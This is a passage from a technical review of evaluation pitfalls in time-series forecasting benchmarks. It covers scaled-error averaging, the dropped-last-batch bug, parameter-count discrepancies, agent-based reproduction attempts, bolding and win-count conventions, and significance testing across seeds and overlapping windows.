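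The type of naive forecast matters too. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduced TimesFM, divides a model's MAE by that of a forecast that repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon. Suppose the example series continues with 14, 24, 34, 24. Repeating the last value, 22, gives an average error of 6, while the seasonal naive forecast has an average error of 2. A model with an average error of 3 has a relative error of 0.5 against the last-value forecast and 1.5 against the seasonal one. It looks twice as good as a naive forecast in one table and clearly worse than a naive forecast in the other. (The paper leaves the datasets from the Informer benchmark on the standardised scale.)

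On a single series, none of these choices can change the ranking of the models, because they all share the same divisor. But in an average over many series, each divisor acts as a weight. A series that hardly changes over the training period has a very small *Q* and can dominate the average. Galindo Padilha and colleagues add a small constant to *Q*, which prevents division by zero, but such a series can still dominate.

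### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The influence of the divisor depends on how researchers average the scaled errors. Suppose model A has errors of 2 and 9 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 3 and 7. The table gives their average scaled errors for two different naive forecasts:

| Errors of the naive forecast | A, arithmetic | B, arithmetic | A, geometric | B, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
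| 4 and 10 | **0.700** | 0.725 | **0.671** | 0.725 |
| 8 and 10 | 0.575 | **0.538** | **0.474** | 0.512 |

A weaker naive forecast on the first task changes the winner from A to B under arithmetic averaging, but A wins both times under geometric averaging. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators, so changing the naive forecast multiplies every model's score by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

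*It's TIME* (2026) introduced the TIME benchmark, which uses geometric averages to compare 12 pretrained forecasters on 98 tasks. It divides each model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast before averaging. As in fev-bench, halving one error and doubling another cancel out. The paper adds that a geometric mean is less sensitive to outliers and that a score of 1 still means a model matches the seasonal naive forecast. But the benchmark first takes arithmetic averages within each unit that it normalises, so the season length can still affect the weights of individual series within a unit.

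A few series can heavily distort an arithmetic average. In the results of Galindo Padilha and colleagues, choosing the best pipeline for each series reduced the MLP's mean MASE by 96%, from 31.88 to 1.13, but the average reduction per series was only 59%. A relatively small number of series with very large errors caused much of the difference.

A geometric average can hide such failures. If a model's error is 10% below the naive forecast's on 99 tasks and 100 times as high on the last one, the geometric average of its relative errors is 0.94 and the arithmetic average is 1.89. The geometric average suggests a useful model, but a company that relied on it for all 100 tasks might not find it useful. Averaging ranks avoids choosing a divisor for each task, but it hides the failure even more, because last place counts the same whether a model loses by 1% or by a factor of 100.

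## Errors in test code and attempts to reproduce published numbers

Researchers can give every model the same data, tuning and preprocessing and still report incorrect error figures, because their test code may not score every forecast. The best-documented fault is a setting that drops the last batch, which discards the final test windows. It spread from the code of one influential paper and distorted results on the small ETT datasets for years.

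### The dropped last batch

Test code usually runs a model on windows in fixed-size batches because this is faster. If the number of windows isn't a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete, and some code discards it. This does little harm in training, because the code shuffles the windows and leaves out different ones each round. But test windows normally stay in chronological order, so the code always discards the latest ones.

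ETTh2 has 2,545 test windows at a horizon of 336. With a batch size of 32, 79 full batches hold 2,528 windows and the remaining 17 are lost. Qiu and colleagues measured the MSE of three models on this dataset with the setting switched on:

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | FEDformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | **0.4120** | 0.4874 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | **0.4084** | 0.4831 |
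| 64 | 49 | **0.3999** | 0.4022 | 0.4726 |
| 128 | 113 | **0.3750** | 0.3921 | 0.4539 |
| 256 | 241 | **0.3561** | 0.3825 | 0.4360 |
| 512 | 497 | **0.3483** | 0.3736 | 0.4251 |

The error falls by 17% for PatchTST, 9% for FEDformer and 13% for DLinear from the top row to the bottom. PatchTST has a higher error than FEDformer at batch sizes of 1 and 32, but a lower error from 64 upwards.

All three models lose the same windows in each row, so treating the models equally doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Unequal batch sizes can distort it much more. PatchTST tested in batches of 512 would appear 15% better than FEDformer tested in batches of 32, although FEDformer is slightly better on the full test set.

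### Why the error falls

The table also reveals how the models did on the discarded windows, assuming that each column shows one trained model tested with different batch sizes. If *N* is the number of windows and *r* the number discarded, then

$$E_{\text{discarded}}=\frac{N\,E_{\text{all}}-(N-r)\,E_{\text{kept}}}{r}$$

where each *E* is an average MSE. For the last 113 windows, this gives 1.40 for PatchTST and 0.84 for FEDformer. On the other 2,432 windows, their errors are only 0.375 and 0.392. PatchTST is therefore slightly better on the first 96% of the windows and much worse on the last 4%, which are enough to put it behind overall.

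One likely reason for the high errors is that the end of the test period is furthest from the training data, so the series has had the most time to drift. Overlap between windows also matters, because the targets of the last 113 windows all lie within the final 448 hours and any two of them share at least 224 hours, so one unusual week can raise the error of every window in the group. With a batch size of 512, the last 497 hours of the test period, almost three weeks out of four months, don't appear in any target.

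Nothing guarantees that the error will fall. If a test period ended with a calm stretch, discarding the last windows would raise the average.

The effect is also smaller on larger datasets. ETTm2 has 11,185 test windows at the same horizon, so a batch size of 512 can remove at most 5% of them, compared with 20% on ETTh2.

### SparseTSF before and after the correction

The fault goes back to the Informer code of 2021, which many later researchers reused. Qiu and colleagues described it in 2024, and so did the developers of FITS, a small network that forecasts from a series' frequencies. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseTSF*, published results from both before and after the correction. Their main table contains the old numbers, and a footnote directs readers to the corrected ones in an appendix. These are the MSEs on ETTh2:

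| Horizon | SparseTSF, before | FITS, before | PatchTST, before | SparseTSF, after | FITS, after | PatchTST, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | **0.267** | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.294 | **0.272** | 0.274 |
| 192 | **0.314** | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.339 | **0.333** | 0.338 |
| 336 | **0.312** | 0.340 | 0.329 | 0.359 | **0.355** | 0.367 |
| 720 | **0.370** | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.383 | **0.378** | 0.391 |

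On ETTh1, SparseTSF leads at all four horizons both before and after the correction. On ETTh2, it leads at every horizon before the correction, but FITS leads at every horizon after it. Lin and colleagues say that the corrected results agree with their original conclusions, which is true of ETTh1 but not of ETTh2.

Some changes in the table have causes other than the correction, because Lin and colleagues also reran FITS with a setting of their own choice and took the other corrected baselines from reruns by the FITS developers. SparseTSF's own results are better evidence of the correction's effect. Its average MSE rose by 9% on ETTh2 and 3% on ETTh1, but by less than 2% on Electricity and Traffic.

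The size of the increase at each horizon also fits the explanation. Lin and colleagues used a batch size of 256 for small datasets. If they also used it in testing, they lost 241 windows at a horizon of 336 and 113 at 720. SparseTSF's error on ETTh2 rose by 15% at 336 and by less than 4% at 720.

The correction may also explain an earlier discrepancy. When Saqur and colleagues reran SparseTSF, its MSE on ETTh1 and ETTh2 averaged 0.375, above the published 0.347 in their table. The corrected results in the SparseTSF paper also average 0.375.

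Another response to the fault is to make every model lose the same windows. In *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out that different batch sizes produce test sets of different lengths, and say they kept the lengths equal in their comparisons. But they copied many baseline results from earlier papers, and a single test length can match all of those results only if the original runs lost the same windows. Equal lengths also don't guarantee the right ranking, as the PatchTST and FEDformer results show.

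### Which code still drops the batch

In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues audited the test code in 16 official repositories. Nine keep every test window, while six (RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still discard the last batch by default. RLinear's code was last changed in 2023, before the fault was widely known, but Amplifier's was changed as recently as March 2026.

The xPatch developers kept the setting to match published baselines, but that reason holds only if those baselines used the same batch size. The setting causes trouble when someone copies the xPatch column into a table of corrected results, a practice Ait Yahia and colleagues warn against.

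The remaining repository, for the network S-Mamba, also has the setting switched on, but its code tests one window at a time, so there is never an incomplete batch to discard. Anyone who searched only for the setting's name would wrongly count S-Mamba among the faulty repositories.

The audit describes the code as it stood in September 2026, which may not be the code that produced a published table. SparseTSF's repository is now correct, for example, but the paper's main table still has the old results. The MARO table includes TimeKAN and Amplifier as baselines but takes their results from the SRSNet paper, so the defaults in the two models' official repositories don't show that the numbers are wrong.

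### Parameter counts that differ by a factor of 289

Papers on small forecasting networks often compare the models' sizes as well as their errors. Ait Yahia and colleagues built each network from its official code and counted the trainable parameters. Where they knew the settings, their counts matched the published ones exactly, such as 1,038,240 for DLinear with 720 steps of input and output. But papers give very different sizes for the same baseline. These counts are for the Electricity dataset with 720 input steps:

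| Model | Horizon | Reported in a paper | Counted from official code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | 96 | 462 | 11,826 |
| FITS | 720 | 10,500 | 21,024 |
| FITS | 720 | 133,600 | 21,024 |
| SparseTSF | 96 | 4,509 | 145 |
| SparseTSF | 720 | 1,000 | 925 |

The largest reported size for FITS is 289 times the smallest. Ait Yahia and colleagues list possible causes of such gaps, including the horizon, the number of frequencies the model keeps, and separate weights for each channel. They don't choose between these causes because the papers don't state their settings.

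FITS's own formula points to the number of frequencies. The network keeps the *k* lowest frequencies of the input and maps them to *k′* frequencies that cover both input and forecast. With *L* input steps and a horizon of *H*, the number of weights is

$$k'(k+1),\qquad k'=\left\lfloor \frac{k\,(L+H)}{L}\right\rfloor$$

With a horizon of 96 and *k* = 20, *k′* is 22 and the formula gives 22 × 21 = 462, exactly the smallest reported size. With a horizon of 720 and *k* = 258, it gives 133,644, almost exactly the largest. FITS's default rule produces this *k* when a user asks for eight multiples of the daily frequency. The difference in horizon explains less than a factor of two in size. The two papers therefore probably used very different versions of FITS, and both counts may be correct for the version used.

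The gap between the parameter counts of 10,500 and 21,024 has a simpler cause. FITS uses complex numbers as weights, and some researchers count each weight as one parameter, while others count its real and imaginary parts separately.

These differences can change which model appears smaller. The PhaseFormer paper reports 4,509 parameters for SparseTSF and, on most datasets, 1,156 for PhaseFormer, which makes PhaseFormer about a quarter of SparseTSF's size. But SparseTSF's official configuration has only 145 parameters, which makes PhaseFormer about eight times as large. The PhaseFormer researchers may have tested a larger SparseTSF, in which case their count would be right, but readers need to know that. PhaseFormer's size on Traffic is uncertain by a factor of about 240, because the released script doesn't match the paper.

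### Rebuilding models from their papers

Only about one in five of 1,707 forecasting preprints since 2020 links to code, according to *TSFLab* (October 2026). To check the others, researchers usually have to rebuild the model from its description. *TSFLab* tested how well AI coding agents could do this with four papers from mid-2026 that had no official code. Each agent had four hours and one graphics processor to reproduce a paper's reported forecast errors on ETTh1 and Traffic at the four standard horizons. Three attempts per paper gave 96 scheduled results.

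The team repeated the experiment in four set-ups, using the same agent (OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Luna) and the same papers. In one set-up, the agent had the TSFLab workbench, which provides written guidance, reusable model parts and a shared program for running experiments. In the others, it had the TSLib library, the TFB benchmark code or an empty directory. With the workbench, 73% of the scheduled results came within 10% of the paper's MSE, compared with 21% to 46% in the other set-ups.

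The papers were the same each time, so many of the failures must have come from the agent or its tools. The team found some of the causes by removing parts of the workbench. Without the written guidance, only 3 of 12 attempts passed a review of their methods, and every rejected attempt had split ETTh1 at the wrong points. This mistake is easy to make because the standard split uses only the first 14,400 of the 17,420 hours. If an agent applied a 70/10/20 split to all the hours, its test set would share only 464 hours with the standard one.

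Without the shared program for running experiments, 5 of 12 attempts passed. Some agents tuned their models on test scores, and some averaged the errors over batches instead of over windows. Averaging over batches gives an incomplete last batch too much weight. In the PatchTST example with a batch size of 32, the last batch of 17 windows would count as much as a full batch, and the MSE would be about 0.426 instead of 0.420.

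All 12 attempts with the full workbench passed the review, which checked the data split, the scaling and whether the code scored every test window. Yet about 26 of their 96 results missed the published MSE by more than 10%. The papers leave out important settings. One omits the learning rate, another omits the optimiser, and a third gives only the search range for its settings. The agent may have guessed these wrongly or misunderstood the model, or the published number may be wrong. If a paper's own test code dropped the last batch, a correct rerun could also miss its result. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a paper unless the person running it can rule out their own mistakes.

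Even a successful rerun may not confirm which model is better, because 10% is a wide tolerance. MARO leads SRSNet by about 2% on the ETT datasets, so two reruns that each came within 10% of the published errors could easily reverse their order.

### One forecast or 256 samples

Reruns of pretrained forecasters can be far more exact because they require no retraining. Sikder and Pillutla ran TimesFM-3 and Timestral-209M on 12 GIFT-Eval configurations and matched the published scores to about six digits.

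Toto was harder to match because its forecast is a probability distribution, which users can turn into a single number in several ways. If the user doesn't specify a number of samples, Toto returns one point forecast. With this default, its average scaled error on the 12 configurations was 0.813, 5.5% above the 0.770 in the leaderboard's files, and scores on individual configurations differed by up to 29%. GIFT-Eval's reference notebook instead draws 256 samples and scores their median. With that setting, Sikder and Pillutla came within 0.02% of the leaderboard average.

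They attribute the gap mainly to the number of samples, but the notebook also switches on a cache and two numerical options, so they didn't isolate the cause. The gap is almost half the 11.8% difference between the best and worst of GIFT-Eval's top ten on its long series.

A simple case shows why the number of samples matters. Suppose a forecast is the average of *n* independent samples from a distribution with mean *μ* and variance *v*. For a true value *y*, the expected squared error is

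$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}-y)^2\right]=(\mu-y)^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

The second term is sampling noise, which more samples reduce. If the model's distribution is exactly right, the first term also averages *v*, so the total is 1.20*v* with five samples and 1.02*v* with 50, a reduction of 15%. Real models may gain less. Yang and colleagues average 50 samples from their model and report that this changes its performance by no more than 5% compared with five samples, but 5% is still larger than many of the margins in benchmark tables.

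### What released code guarantees

Researchers found the dropped batch and most of the parameter gaps by reading or running public code. A table of MSEs doesn't show how many windows the test included, and a model's description rarely gives every detail. Results without code, which include most of the top entries on GIFT-Eval, are much harder to check this way.

Released code doesn't guarantee that a published number is correct, or even that someone can reproduce it. The developers may have changed the code since the paper appeared, as with SparseTSF, or the released settings may differ from those in the paper, as with PhaseFormer. To account for code changes, Ait Yahia and colleagues record the exact version of each repository they checked. Code also needs upkeep, and in April 2026 TSLib's maintainers announced that they no longer had the capacity to provide it.

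Working code can also be misused. In another TSFLab experiment, agents tested eight published methods on two new datasets, with three attempts per method on each dataset. The workbench already contained all eight methods, but reviewers still rejected 6 of the 48 results.

Publishing saved test results alongside code is useful. The repositories for CycleNet and the related network TQNet include the test errors from every random seed, so Ait Yahia and colleagues could average them without training any models. If such files also recorded the number of windows scored, a dropped batch would be easy to spot. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 336, the file would show 2,048 windows instead of 2,545.

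## Bold type, win counts and averages

Few readers will study every error value in a benchmark table, even when all of them are correct. The full long-term results in *Time-LLM* give two error measures for each of 12 models in 40 rows, or 960 numbers. Most readers probably look at the bold numbers, the row of win counts and any averages. These summaries leave out most of the information, and researchers have some freedom in how they produce them.

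### What bold type hides

Bold type looks the same whether a lead is large or tiny. In the typical table that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto print, one method has the lowest MSE on ETTm1 at all four horizons, leading by 0.001 at a horizon of 96 and by 0.014 at 720. A different method has the lowest MAE at all four horizons.

No one seems to have counted how forecasting papers use bold type, but there is a count for medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference. More than 80% put the best result in bold, but only 13% of the image classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median difference in performance was 0.01, on measures that run from 0 to 1.

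The NeurIPS checklist, which *STRABLE* (2026) reproduces, covers whether a paper gives error bars or significance tests for the experiments behind its main claims and how they were calculated, but it has no rule for bold type. A paper can therefore comply and still use bold for a lead that lies well within its error bars.

### Choosing the bold number

Rounding affects how many winners a table has. Brigato and colleagues print their errors to four decimal places, and only one of their 14 datasets has a tie for the lowest average MSE. With two decimal places, six would. On BeijingAir, for example, 0.5801, 0.5818 and 0.5829 would all become 0.58. Rounding can also exaggerate a gap. To three places, 0.2244 and 0.2246 become 0.224 and 0.225.

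When two scores round to the same number, researchers who pick the winner before rounding may put only one in bold, while those who pick it afterwards count both models as winners. *Time-LLM* reports an average MSE of 0.225 on Weather for both its own model and PatchTST, so a reader can't tell whether either was ahead. A paper could also credit only its own model in an exact tie, but there is no evidence of how often this happens.

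**Separate groups** of models can each have their own bold number. *Towards Foundation Time Series Model* (2024) highlights the best zero-shot model, which receives no training on the target dataset, separately from the best supervised one. PatchTST, a supervised model, has an average MAE of 0.386, compared with about 0.820 for the closest zero-shot approach trained only on synthetic data. The caption states the rule and a double line separates the groups, so an attentive reader won't be misled. Without them, a reader could mistake a bold number for the best in the row when its error was twice as high as another model's.

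**Comparing one model's best run with other models' averages** would be much harder to justify. Brigato and colleagues report both average and best results for their three seeds, so readers can calculate the effect. On Exchange, TimeXer has an average MSE of 0.6973 and a best of 0.6667, while iTransformer has an average of 0.6995 and a best of 0.6621. A paper could report a 5% lead for iTransformer by comparing its best result with TimeXer's average, or almost the same lead for TimeXer by comparing its best result with iTransformer's average.

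The next table repeats this calculation for all 14 datasets:

| Model | Datasets won when all models use averages | Datasets won when only this model uses its best result |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 5 | 5 |
| PatchTST | 3 | 6 |
| TimeXer | 3 | 4 |
| iTransformer | 2 | 5 |
| TimeMixer | 2 | 4 |

PatchTST would double its wins and take first place from DLinear, whose results barely vary between seeds. This shows how much the practice could matter with only three seeds, but it isn't evidence that any paper has done it.

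### Counting wins

Many papers add up the bold numbers. Brigato and colleagues collected the win rates that five models had in the papers introducing them:

| Model | Lowest MSE | Lowest MAE |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| TimeMixer, shared settings | 93.8% | 100% |
| TimeMixer, searched settings | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| iTransformer, each dataset and horizon separately | 33.3% | 47.2% |
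| iTransformer, after averaging | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 60.7% |

These win rates aren't directly comparable, because each model was tested against a different set of models, and most were tested only against older ones. Win rates also depend on the error measure. PatchTST won 87.5% of comparisons on MSE but only 59.4% on MAE.

PatchTST's 87.5% is consistent with 28 wins out of 32 results, from eight datasets at four horizons each. These results are not independent, because all four horizons use the same test period and a 720-step forecast includes the first 96 steps. A model that suits one dataset will probably win at several of its horizons, so the total counts the same strength several times.

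*Time-LLM* reports the best performance in "36 out of 40 instances". The 40 instances are the rows of its full table, which has five rows for each of eight datasets, one per horizon and one for the average across horizons. Eight of the 40 rows therefore only summarise the other 32. Half of the rows come from the ETT datasets.

The scoring is also generous, with 54 first places for 40 rows (36 for Time-LLM, 17 for PatchTST and one for DLinear). A model probably gets credit for a row if it leads on either MSE or MAE. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 336, PatchTST has the lower MSE (0.422 compared with 0.430) and Time-LLM has the lower MAE (0.427 compared with 0.436), so the row could count as a win for both.

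A stricter count uses only the dataset averages and treats the two measures separately. On that count, Time-LLM has the lowest error outright in 10 of 16 cases, ties in two and loses four. Its average MSE is only 1.4% below PatchTST's, and would be about 0.6% below without ETTm1. Readers would infer a much clearer lead from "36 out of 40" than from these figures.

### Merging related datasets

Averaging related results first is one way to avoid counting them repeatedly. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe averaging over the four horizons as standard practice, and the iTransformer paper also averaged over the four ETT datasets. After averaging, iTransformer's share of wins on MSE rose from 33.3% to 71.4%, as the table of win rates shows.

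Averaging over the horizons probably accounts for more than half of that rise. According to Brigato and colleagues, iTransformer was the best model on five of nine datasets, or 55.6%, before its developers merged the ETT sets. The remaining four were the ETT sets, so merging them turned four losses into one. (The two percentages may not cover exactly the same datasets. Merging four of nine would leave six, but 71.4% is five out of seven.)

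The developers justified the merger by the similarity of the ETT sets, which is a good reason. But readers who see only one of the two win rates will get very different impressions depending on which one they see. Merging doesn't always help a new model. TimeXer won on six of seven datasets, and four of the seven are ETT sets. A merger would leave it with three or four wins out of four, which could lower or raise its win rate. Reporting both counts, or using a grouping fixed before the results were known, avoids the suspicion that a paper's authors chose the better-looking count.

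*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) uses a similar idea to compare types of model. Each dataset is worth one point, split equally among the methods tied for first. Under this rule, MARO's score in the table discussed earlier would fall from four to three and a third, because it would share the Weather point with Amplifier and PatchTST. The points for all methods would then add up to five, the number of datasets.

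### One dataset can decide an average

An average takes the size of each lead into account, but one dataset can outweigh all the rest. Over 14 datasets, iTransformer's average MSE was 0.57 and TimeXer's was 0.71, a gap of 20%. About 98% of that gap came from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, where iTransformer's MSE was 1.69 and TimeXer's was 3.65. When Brigato and colleagues removed that dataset, iTransformer scored 0.48, TimeXer 0.49, PatchTST 0.50 and DLinear 0.51.

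MotorImagery has this much influence because its errors are so large. It accounts for 37% of TimeXer's total error across the datasets, while BenzeneConcentration accounts for less than 1%, even though TimeXer's error there is 11 times DLinear's (0.0915 compared with 0.0082). A model could fail badly on BenzeneConcentration with hardly any effect on its average.

A single dataset can dominate an average. TimeMixer's failed training on Exchange raised its average over all 14 datasets to 2,408. Without Exchange, its average would be 0.725, between TimeXer's 0.713 and PatchTST's 0.738.

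The large error on Exchange and iTransformer's low error on MotorImagery are both real results, so removing MotorImagery does not correct the average. Someone who needed forecasts of brain activity would care a great deal about the MotorImagery result. Removing it does show that the average supports a narrower claim: iTransformer was much better than the other models on one dataset and about as good on the rest.

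In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) proposes three simple checks for a model that leads on average score. The model passes all three if its average lead is large compared with the lead's variation across datasets, if it wins on more than 60% of datasets, and if it would keep its lead after the removal of up to a fifth of them. Oh applied the checks to the top models on ten public leaderboards, including one for time series. In more than half of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check.

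iTransformer's lead over PatchTST fails two. Its average MSE is 23% lower, and the lead is just large enough to pass the first check. But it has the lower error on only six of the 14 datasets. Removing MotorImagery and BeijingAir, a seventh of the collection, would put PatchTST marginally ahead, at 0.4746 to 0.4752.

Averages can also favor a model that is never the best. Saqur and colleagues illustrate this with an invented contest in running, cricket, soccer and chess, in which one of the researchers beats Usain Bolt and Magnus Carlsen on a weighted average. They chose the numbers and weights to produce this result, so the example shows only that such a result is possible. Whether this is a fault depends on the user's needs. A company with thousands of varied series may want a model that is reliable across all of them, but a grid operator needs the model that forecasts electricity best.

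### Three summaries, three winners

A third option is the mean rank, a model's average position across the datasets. The three summaries can disagree completely, as in this invented example with three models:

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.20** | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2 | **0.30** | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 3 | **0.40** | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.54 | **0.50** |
| 5 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.63 |
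| 6 | 2.10 | **1.20** | 2.00 |
| Win count | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| Mean error | 0.703 | **0.555** | 0.677 |
| Mean rank | 2.00 | 2.17 | **1.83** |

A has the most wins, but all three are by 0.01 and it comes last on the other datasets. C wins only once but never comes last, so it has the best mean rank. B has the lowest mean error because of dataset 6. Without that dataset, C would have the lowest.

Real results can also have different winners depending on the summary measure. With each model's best results from the comparison by Brigato and colleagues, TimeMixer has the most wins on MSE with four, iTransformer has the lowest mean error at 0.550, and PatchTST has the best mean rank at 2.71. One of TimeMixer's wins depends on the Electricity figure that is probably a copying mistake. Without that win, DLinear would have the most, and the three measures would still have different winners.

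Mean ranks ignore the size of differences, as *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) points out. They also depend on which other models are in the table. Brigato and colleagues built iPatch, a hybrid of iTransformer and PatchTST, to demonstrate how a new model might be evaluated. Before they added iPatch, iTransformer shared the best mean rank, 2.93, with PatchTST and TimeXer. Afterwards, iTransformer shared the worst, 3.71, with DLinear, although its errors had not changed. Its rank fell because iPatch beat it on 11 of 14 datasets but beat each of the others on only seven or eight.

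### Radar charts

Papers often summarise results in a radar chart, which has one axis per dataset, all starting from the same centre. A line joins each model's values into a polygon. Brigato and colleagues found that charts with absolute errors on the axes can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. They mention the iTransformer and TFB papers as examples that use this scale.

An axis that covers only a narrow range of errors exaggerates the differences between models. On Weather, the five models' average MSEs run from 0.2237 to 0.2442, a difference of 9%. If the axis started at 0.22 in the centre, the worst model's point would be more than six times as far out as the best one's. A single scale from 0 to 5 for every dataset would instead shrink the 11-fold difference between DLinear and TimeXer on BenzeneConcentration to less than 2% of the axis.

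The chart avoids both problems if each error is divided by a common reference, such as the best error on that dataset, and every axis uses the same scale starting at zero. The filled area can still mislead, because a model with errors 10% higher on every axis has a polygon 21% larger in area. A plain dot chart of relative errors shows the same information without this effect.

### Fairer ways to highlight results

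Several changes would make these summaries more accurate, but most of them make a table harder to read.

The easiest improvement is to state the bolding rule in the caption, for example, "Bold marks the lowest average over three seeds among all models in the row, before rounding; tied models are all in bold." This adds a line of text and lets readers recognise a poor rule, though it doesn't improve the rule.

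Printing the spread over seeds shows whether a lead is larger than the variation between training runs, but it roughly doubles the number of values in a table. Brigato and colleagues' main table has 20 values per dataset for only five models, because it gives the average and the best result for both error measures. The same treatment would bring *Time-LLM*'s full table to 1,920 values. Copied baselines often lack a published spread. When neither of two results has one, Ritzert's leaderboard treats any difference between them as significant, so a paper that omits the spread can get a clearer win than one that reports it.

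Researchers can also bold every result close to the best, but they have to define "close". *SparseCoder* (2023), a study of source-code analysis, highlights every result within 0.35 standard deviations of the best. It takes the standard deviation across the models in a row, not across repeated runs, so one very bad model can make all the others look equally good. Under this rule, TimeMixer's error of 33,705 on Exchange would widen the margin to about 5,000, and all four other models would be highlighted. Without TimeMixer, the margin would be 0.013, and only TimeXer and iTransformer would qualify.

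A fixed percentage avoids that problem, but the choice of percentage can matter just as much. These are the numbers of datasets, out of 14, on which each model's average MSE would be in bold:

| Model | Lowest only | Within 1% of the lowest | Within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | **5** | **6** | 6 |
| PatchTST | 3 | 4 | **8** |
| TimeXer | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| iTransformer | 2 | 4 | 7 |
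| TimeMixer | 2 | 4 | 7 |

DLinear has the most bold results under the first two rules and shares last place under the third. A margin based on measured noise is less arbitrary than a percentage, although the spread across seeds covers only part of the noise. Both kinds of margin remove the single winner that makes bold type convenient, which is an advantage when the models are that close.

Relative differences show the size of a lead directly. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024), a critique of the small network FITS, lists the percentage difference between FITS and its best rival, including cases where FITS loses. At a horizon of 96, the difference is +4.20% on Weather and −6.74% on Traffic. These percentages are calculated by dividing by FITS's own error. Dividing by the rival's error, which is more usual, would give +4.0% and −7.2%, so a table should state its divisor. Percentages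 can also make trivial differences look important. PatchTST's MSE on BenzeneConcentration is 35% higher than DLinear's, but both are close to 0.01, which is tiny compared with the variation in the data.

*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) notes that full tables easily overwhelm readers, and that any summary short enough to read discards much of the information. It recommends making the full tables available alongside the summary. For a forecasting paper, a sensible compromise is a short main table with relative differences and a stated bolding rule, plus an appendix or data file with every error and its spread.

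Researchers can also word their claims more precisely, which Oh recommends because it requires no new experiments. For example, they could replace "iTransformer achieves state-of-the-art performance" with "iTransformer had the lowest average MSE over 14 datasets, mainly because of MotorImagery", which is only slightly longer and which readers can check against the table.

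## Whether a difference is larger than chance

One model can beat another in a benchmark table without being better in general. Training involves random choices, the test data cover only one period, and the datasets are a small sample of those the models might have to forecast. All three add noise to a comparison, and measuring one doesn't rule out the others.

### Random seeds

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so training the same model with different seeds gives slightly different errors. Many papers use only one seed. *AROpt* (2026), which describes a training method for forecasters, uses seed 2023 for all its main results because earlier code did. Its appendix repeats the Weather experiments with five seeds, and most of the standard deviations are below 0.005.

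Seed noise depends on the dataset and the horizon. In *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025), the standard deviation of the MSE over five seeds at a horizon of 720 is 0.013 on ETTh1 and 0.012 on ETTh2. On Weather, it is at most 0.001 at any horizon.

*OrangeTree* (2026), which introduces a forecaster built from linear models and decision trees, reports an average MSE over five seeds of 0.432 on ETTh1, against 0.438 for the best baseline. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.008, larger than the lead of 0.006. The five-seed average has a standard error of about 0.004. But if the baseline's number comes from one run and varies as much between seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009, and the lead could easily be due to chance. On ETTm1 and Weather, the standard deviation is only 0.001 and the leads are 0.011 and 0.008, so variation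 between seeds is unlikely to explain them.

Some papers test such differences formally. *Multi-Order Wavelet Derivative Transform for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) applies t-tests to the results of five runs and finds its model's improvements significant for most datasets and horizons. This is evidence that the models would rank in the same order with new seeds on the same test data. Tests across seeds, however many are run, don't provide evidence that the model would do better in another year or on another dataset.

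### Overlapping test windows

The 2,545 test windows of ETTh2 at a horizon of 336 overlap so heavily that neighbouring ones have nearly the same errors. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) gives the exact correlation between two overlapping averages of independent values:

$$\text{correlation}=\frac{\max(W-h,\,0)}{W}$$

where *W* is the number of values in each average and *h* is the number of steps between their starting points. With *W* = 336 and *h* = 1, the correlation is 0.997.

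Suppose a model's squared errors were independent from hour to hour, and the error for a given hour were the same in every window that includes it. The windows together would then contain as much information as about eight independent ones. Treating every window as independent would make the standard error about 18 times too small. Real errors also tend to persist from one hour to the next, which reduces the information further.

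Economists often compare two forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in their errors by a standard error that allows for correlation over time. *ForeComp* (2026), which presents software for such tests, warns that their false-alarm rates are least reliable when the test period is short relative to how long the correlation lasts. Another approach is to resample blocks of time. *Hopformer* (2026) averages each method's errors over seeds, takes the difference between two methods at each forecast date, and resamples blocks of dates 10,000 times. It keeps all the series together in each draw because one event can affect many of them at once.

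That kind of dependence matters when researchers pool errors from many series. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared forecasting methods on monthly sales at an online marketplace. They used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare each method with the company's own. For the market total, with 126 errors per method, no method was significantly better. For 1,887 individual customers, with 66,068 errors, 19 of 24 methods were significantly better.

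Islam and Mohammed attribute the contrast to the number of pooled errors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the company's method was also less competitive on individual customers (23rd of 25) than on the market total (second of 19). They also averaged the differences over all customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better, so dependence between customers didn't change the conclusion, though it could have if the margins had been smaller.

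### The sample of datasets

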